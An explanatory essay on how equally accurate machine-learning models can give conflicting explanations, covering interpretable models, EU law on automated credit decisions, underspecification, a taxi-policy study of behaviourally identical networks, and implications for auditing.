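Researchers disagree about what to do when good models have different explanations. One response is to treat the explanations as complementary. Biecek and Samek, in *Position*, the 2024 paper on the aims of explainable AI, illustrate this with the story of blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. The comparison fits several explanations of one model. For example, the PD profile of f = x₁ + c · x₁x₂ hides the interaction, and the individual curves reveal it. The comparison fits two models less well, because the profiles of 2x₁ and 2x₂ do not combine into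 a fuller description of either model. Together, though, they show that the data permit more than one description, which Biecek and Samek give as one reason to study the whole set of good models.

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes two other attitudes in research on fairness. Some researchers use the choice between good models to pursue fairness with little loss of accuracy. Others worry that decisions about individuals are arbitrary, because another model would have treated them differently. The two attitudes are compatible, because when accuracy does not determine which model to use, the developer can choose one for a good reason, but without such a reason the choice is arbitrary.

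Domain knowledge can give a reason to prefer one model over another. Rudin and co-authors see the large number of good models as an opportunity for experts to choose one that makes sense to them. Kobylińska and colleagues did this when they preferred the models in which slow clotting lowers a patient's chance of survival. This is sound when the data favour neither model, since only prior knowledge can then make one more plausible than the other. But the chosen model's explanation is no longer independent evidence for the knowledge used to choose it, such as the belief that slow clotting is dangerous.

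Biecek and Samek mainly want researchers to use explanations to question models. They distinguish explanations that justify decisions to users from explanations that help developers find and fix faults, and consider the second use neglected. They suggest comparing the model in use with a newly trained challenger to find where the two behave differently. Developers can do this without deciding which explanation is right about the world. In the Rashomon Quartet, for instance, the forest's profile rises with x₃ while the tree's is flat, so a developer would know to test both models on cases where x₃ varies separately from the other features.

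### Whether an interpretable model solves the problem

In 2019, Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. This removes one source of error. The formula of model B shows that it does not use the number of rooms, so nobody has to sample background rows or predict rents for unusual flats to find out. Interpretable models also make some mistakes easier to notice. The algorithm in the pneumonia study produced rules, and a doctor who reads the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death can object immediately.

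However, several interpretable models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman's three regression equations are all readable, but no variable appears in all three. Many small decision trees fit the COMPAS data about equally well. An analyst who chooses one of these trees can accurately describe how it makes predictions, but the others remain just as compatible with the data. A simpler model family may contain fewer good models, but it was the analyst who chose to consider only that family.

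Biecek and Samek also dispute the division of models into transparent and black-box. They write that even ten parameters make a model difficult to analyse, and that calling a model transparent creates the illusion that it is correct and free of bias. The linear model in the Quartet has only three weights, yet one is negative, for a feature that has no effect.

They reply to Rudin that the criticism applies to explanations that hide a model's faults, not to explanations that developers use to find them. The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A hospital could use only readable models and still compare several good ones. Readability makes that comparison practical, because a specialist can read ten short lists of rules and reject the ones that contradict medical knowledge.

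### What is owed to a person affected by a decision

A person who is refused a loan might want to know why the bank's model rejected the application, or whether an equally good model would have given other reasons. European Union law addresses the first question. Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, arose when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

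According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses credit automatically must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit it to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests involved. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* places the customer's right to this explanation in Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation, read together with Article 22.

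The words "actually applied" refer to the system that produced the decision. A lender could not meet this duty by explaining a different model, however accurate that model is. Marginal attributions fit this purpose better than conditional ones, which can assign importance to personal data that the model never used. The press release mentions no duty to disclose what other models would have shown.

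Telling the customer about other models would be useful in two situations. The first is when equally good models disagree about the decision itself. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proves that such disagreement gives a lower bound on the probability that a decision is open to challenge, unless the decision maker has good reason to consider the selected model superior. Suppose that 70 per cent of equally good models reject an applicant and 30 per cent approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 per cent of the models are wrong about this person, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

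If all the good models reject the applicant but their explanations differ, this argument gives a lower bound of zero, so conflicting explanations alone do not show that a decision is wrong.

In the second situation, the models agree on the decision but imply different advice. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who needs £5,000 more income for approval under one model and £15,000 more under another, equally accurate model. If the bank uses the first model, £5,000 is correct. But if it switches to the second model while the applicant is earning the extra £5,000, the applicant will be rejected again. Thackshanaramana makes a similar point about the choice between tree-based and linear models.

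The bank could recommend an extra £15,000, which is enough for both models but three times what the current one requires. It could also promise to honour the original advice for a fixed period, so that the bank, not the applicant, bears the cost of changing the model. *Systemizing Multiplicity* argues that differences between good models matter only where a developer's choice affects real outcomes. By this standard, a warning is worthwhile when another model would change the decision or the advice. Listing every alternative ranking of features would mostly confuse people.

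Regulators also have reason to ask about alternatives because a company that has trained many equally good models can select the one whose explanations look most acceptable. Those explanations would still accurately describe the model it used. Thackshanaramana writes that audits typically check a model's accuracy and report its SHAP values without checking whether another accurate model would give a different explanation for the decision. An auditor could investigate the company's choice if it kept a record of which models it rejected and why.

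### When models with different explanations behave differently

Different explanations can also be a warning that two models will behave differently in new conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. They show that such models can behave very differently once deployed, with examples from image recognition, medicine and language processing.

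A conflict between PD profiles shows that there are specific inputs on which two models differ. If the profiles are D apart at some value of a feature, the models' predictions must differ by at least D for at least one row of the data when the feature is set to that value, because an average of smaller differences could not reach D. With rooms set to 4, the profiles of models A and B are $1,300 and $1,000, which are $300 apart. For the flats in the poor district, model A then predicts $900 and model B predicts $500. The test set contains no large flats there, but the models will disagree by $400 on such flats if they are built.

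The conflict also gives a lower limit on how far the models' predictions will diverge if correlated features become independent. The mean squared difference between the predictions will then be at least the average squared distance between the models' profiles for any one feature. At a correlation of 0.9, the predictions of the models 2x₁ and 2x₂ have a root mean square difference of 0.89. Their profiles for x₁ imply a difference of at least 2 once the features are independent, and the actual value is 2.83. If the outcome is still x₁ + x₂ plus noise with a variance of 1, both models' MSEs rise from 1.2 to 3.

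*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a related result for an explanation that simplifies a model. Such an explanation may be wrong in a region with few cases. If a share λ of new cases comes from that region and the rest from the original distribution, the probability of any event changes by at most λ, but the explanation's error can rise sharply. For example, if the region originally contains 1 per cent of cases and λ is 0.1, the region's share rises to 10.9 per cent. The paper concludes that analysts should explore a collection of explanations.

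The same change of weights can increase the average difference between two models. In the earlier example, two models differ by 10 on one case in seven million. If 1 per cent of new cases fall into that region, the root mean square difference between the models rises from less than 0.004 to 1.

### Policies with identical behaviour

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) tests whether models with different attributions diverge after conditions change. The models are policies, which choose a simulated taxi's action in each state. The taxi has to take passengers to their destinations without running out of fuel. Each policy receives ten features, including the taxi's position, its fuel, the passenger's location and the number of jobs done.

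They calculated an optimal policy for completing five jobs and recorded its action in every state. They then trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, each from a different random seed. To compare the networks' behaviour, they used a model checker, a program that follows every possible course of events rather than a sample. The networks fell into ten groups, and those in the same group behaved identically. The largest group contained 82 networks, all of which were certain to complete the five jobs. The other 18 were trained on the same data but were not certain to complete them.

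Gross and colleagues then ranked the features for each network by how strongly small changes in them affected its output. They list nine rankings that were each shared by at least two networks, covering 21 networks in total. Fuel, for example, was second in some rankings and third in others. The nine rankings were still quite similar, and the lowest rank correlation between any two was 0.85. Thackshanaramana calls a disagreement substantial when the correlation is below 0.5.

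For the second part of the study, they took five networks with identical behaviour but different rankings and increased the number of jobs. The table shows the probability of completing all of them:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
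| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With seven jobs, one policy always succeeded and two always failed, although no test on the original task could have distinguished them. They probably differed because the longer tasks include job counts that never occurred in training while the taxi was still driving.

The study does not show that the different rankings predicted the different results. Gross and colleagues did not check whether networks with more dissimilar rankings diverged more, and they left the link between attributions and particular changes to future work. They also did not test a comparison group of networks with identical rankings, which might have diverged just as much. They had nine sets of such networks, so they could easily have checked. In all nine listed rankings, the number of jobs done was only sixth to eighth in importance, so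 someone who read them would probably not have expected a higher job count to cause trouble.

A majority vote succeeded with up to seven jobs, as good as the best single policy and much better than a random choice among the five. Gross and colleagues also combined the policies by allowing any action that at least one of them would choose. A model checker restricted to these actions could still find a perfect strategy for up to ten jobs, while searching 6,209 states instead of 72,064. But the model checker has to be given the new task, so the result does not mean that the combined policies would have handled the change by themselves.

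### Auditing neural networks

An auditor who checks a neural network's test score and one explanation has evidence about that network only. The next version may behave differently even if the developer changes only the random seed, as the 18 failed taxi policies show. Approval should therefore apply to a particular trained network, and the auditor should repeat the checks after retraining. To approve the training procedure, the auditor would have to examine many networks produced by it.

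Explanations are more useful in an audit if they lead to further tests. The auditor can train several networks with equal scores, compare their profiles, and find the inputs that cause the largest differences. The auditor can then ask an expert which prediction is right or collect real cases of that kind. These tests are still needed when the profiles agree, because two models with opposite interactions can have identical profiles.

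Evidence about language models is limited. Gross and colleagues suggest that text generation could show the same effect, because a language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) after another, much as a policy chooses actions. But their experiments cover only the taxi. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* involves language models as a tool for exploring sets of explanations, which doesn't show whether equally capable language models have conflicting explanations.

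The taxi method would also be hard to apply to language models, because it requires comparing behaviour on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens, compared with 72,064 states in the taxi problem. If two language models have the same benchmark score, we therefore know only that their average performance on that benchmark is equal. Biecek and Samek note that people often use such models for tasks nobody considered during training, which they see as a reason to explore the models' behaviour more thoroughly.
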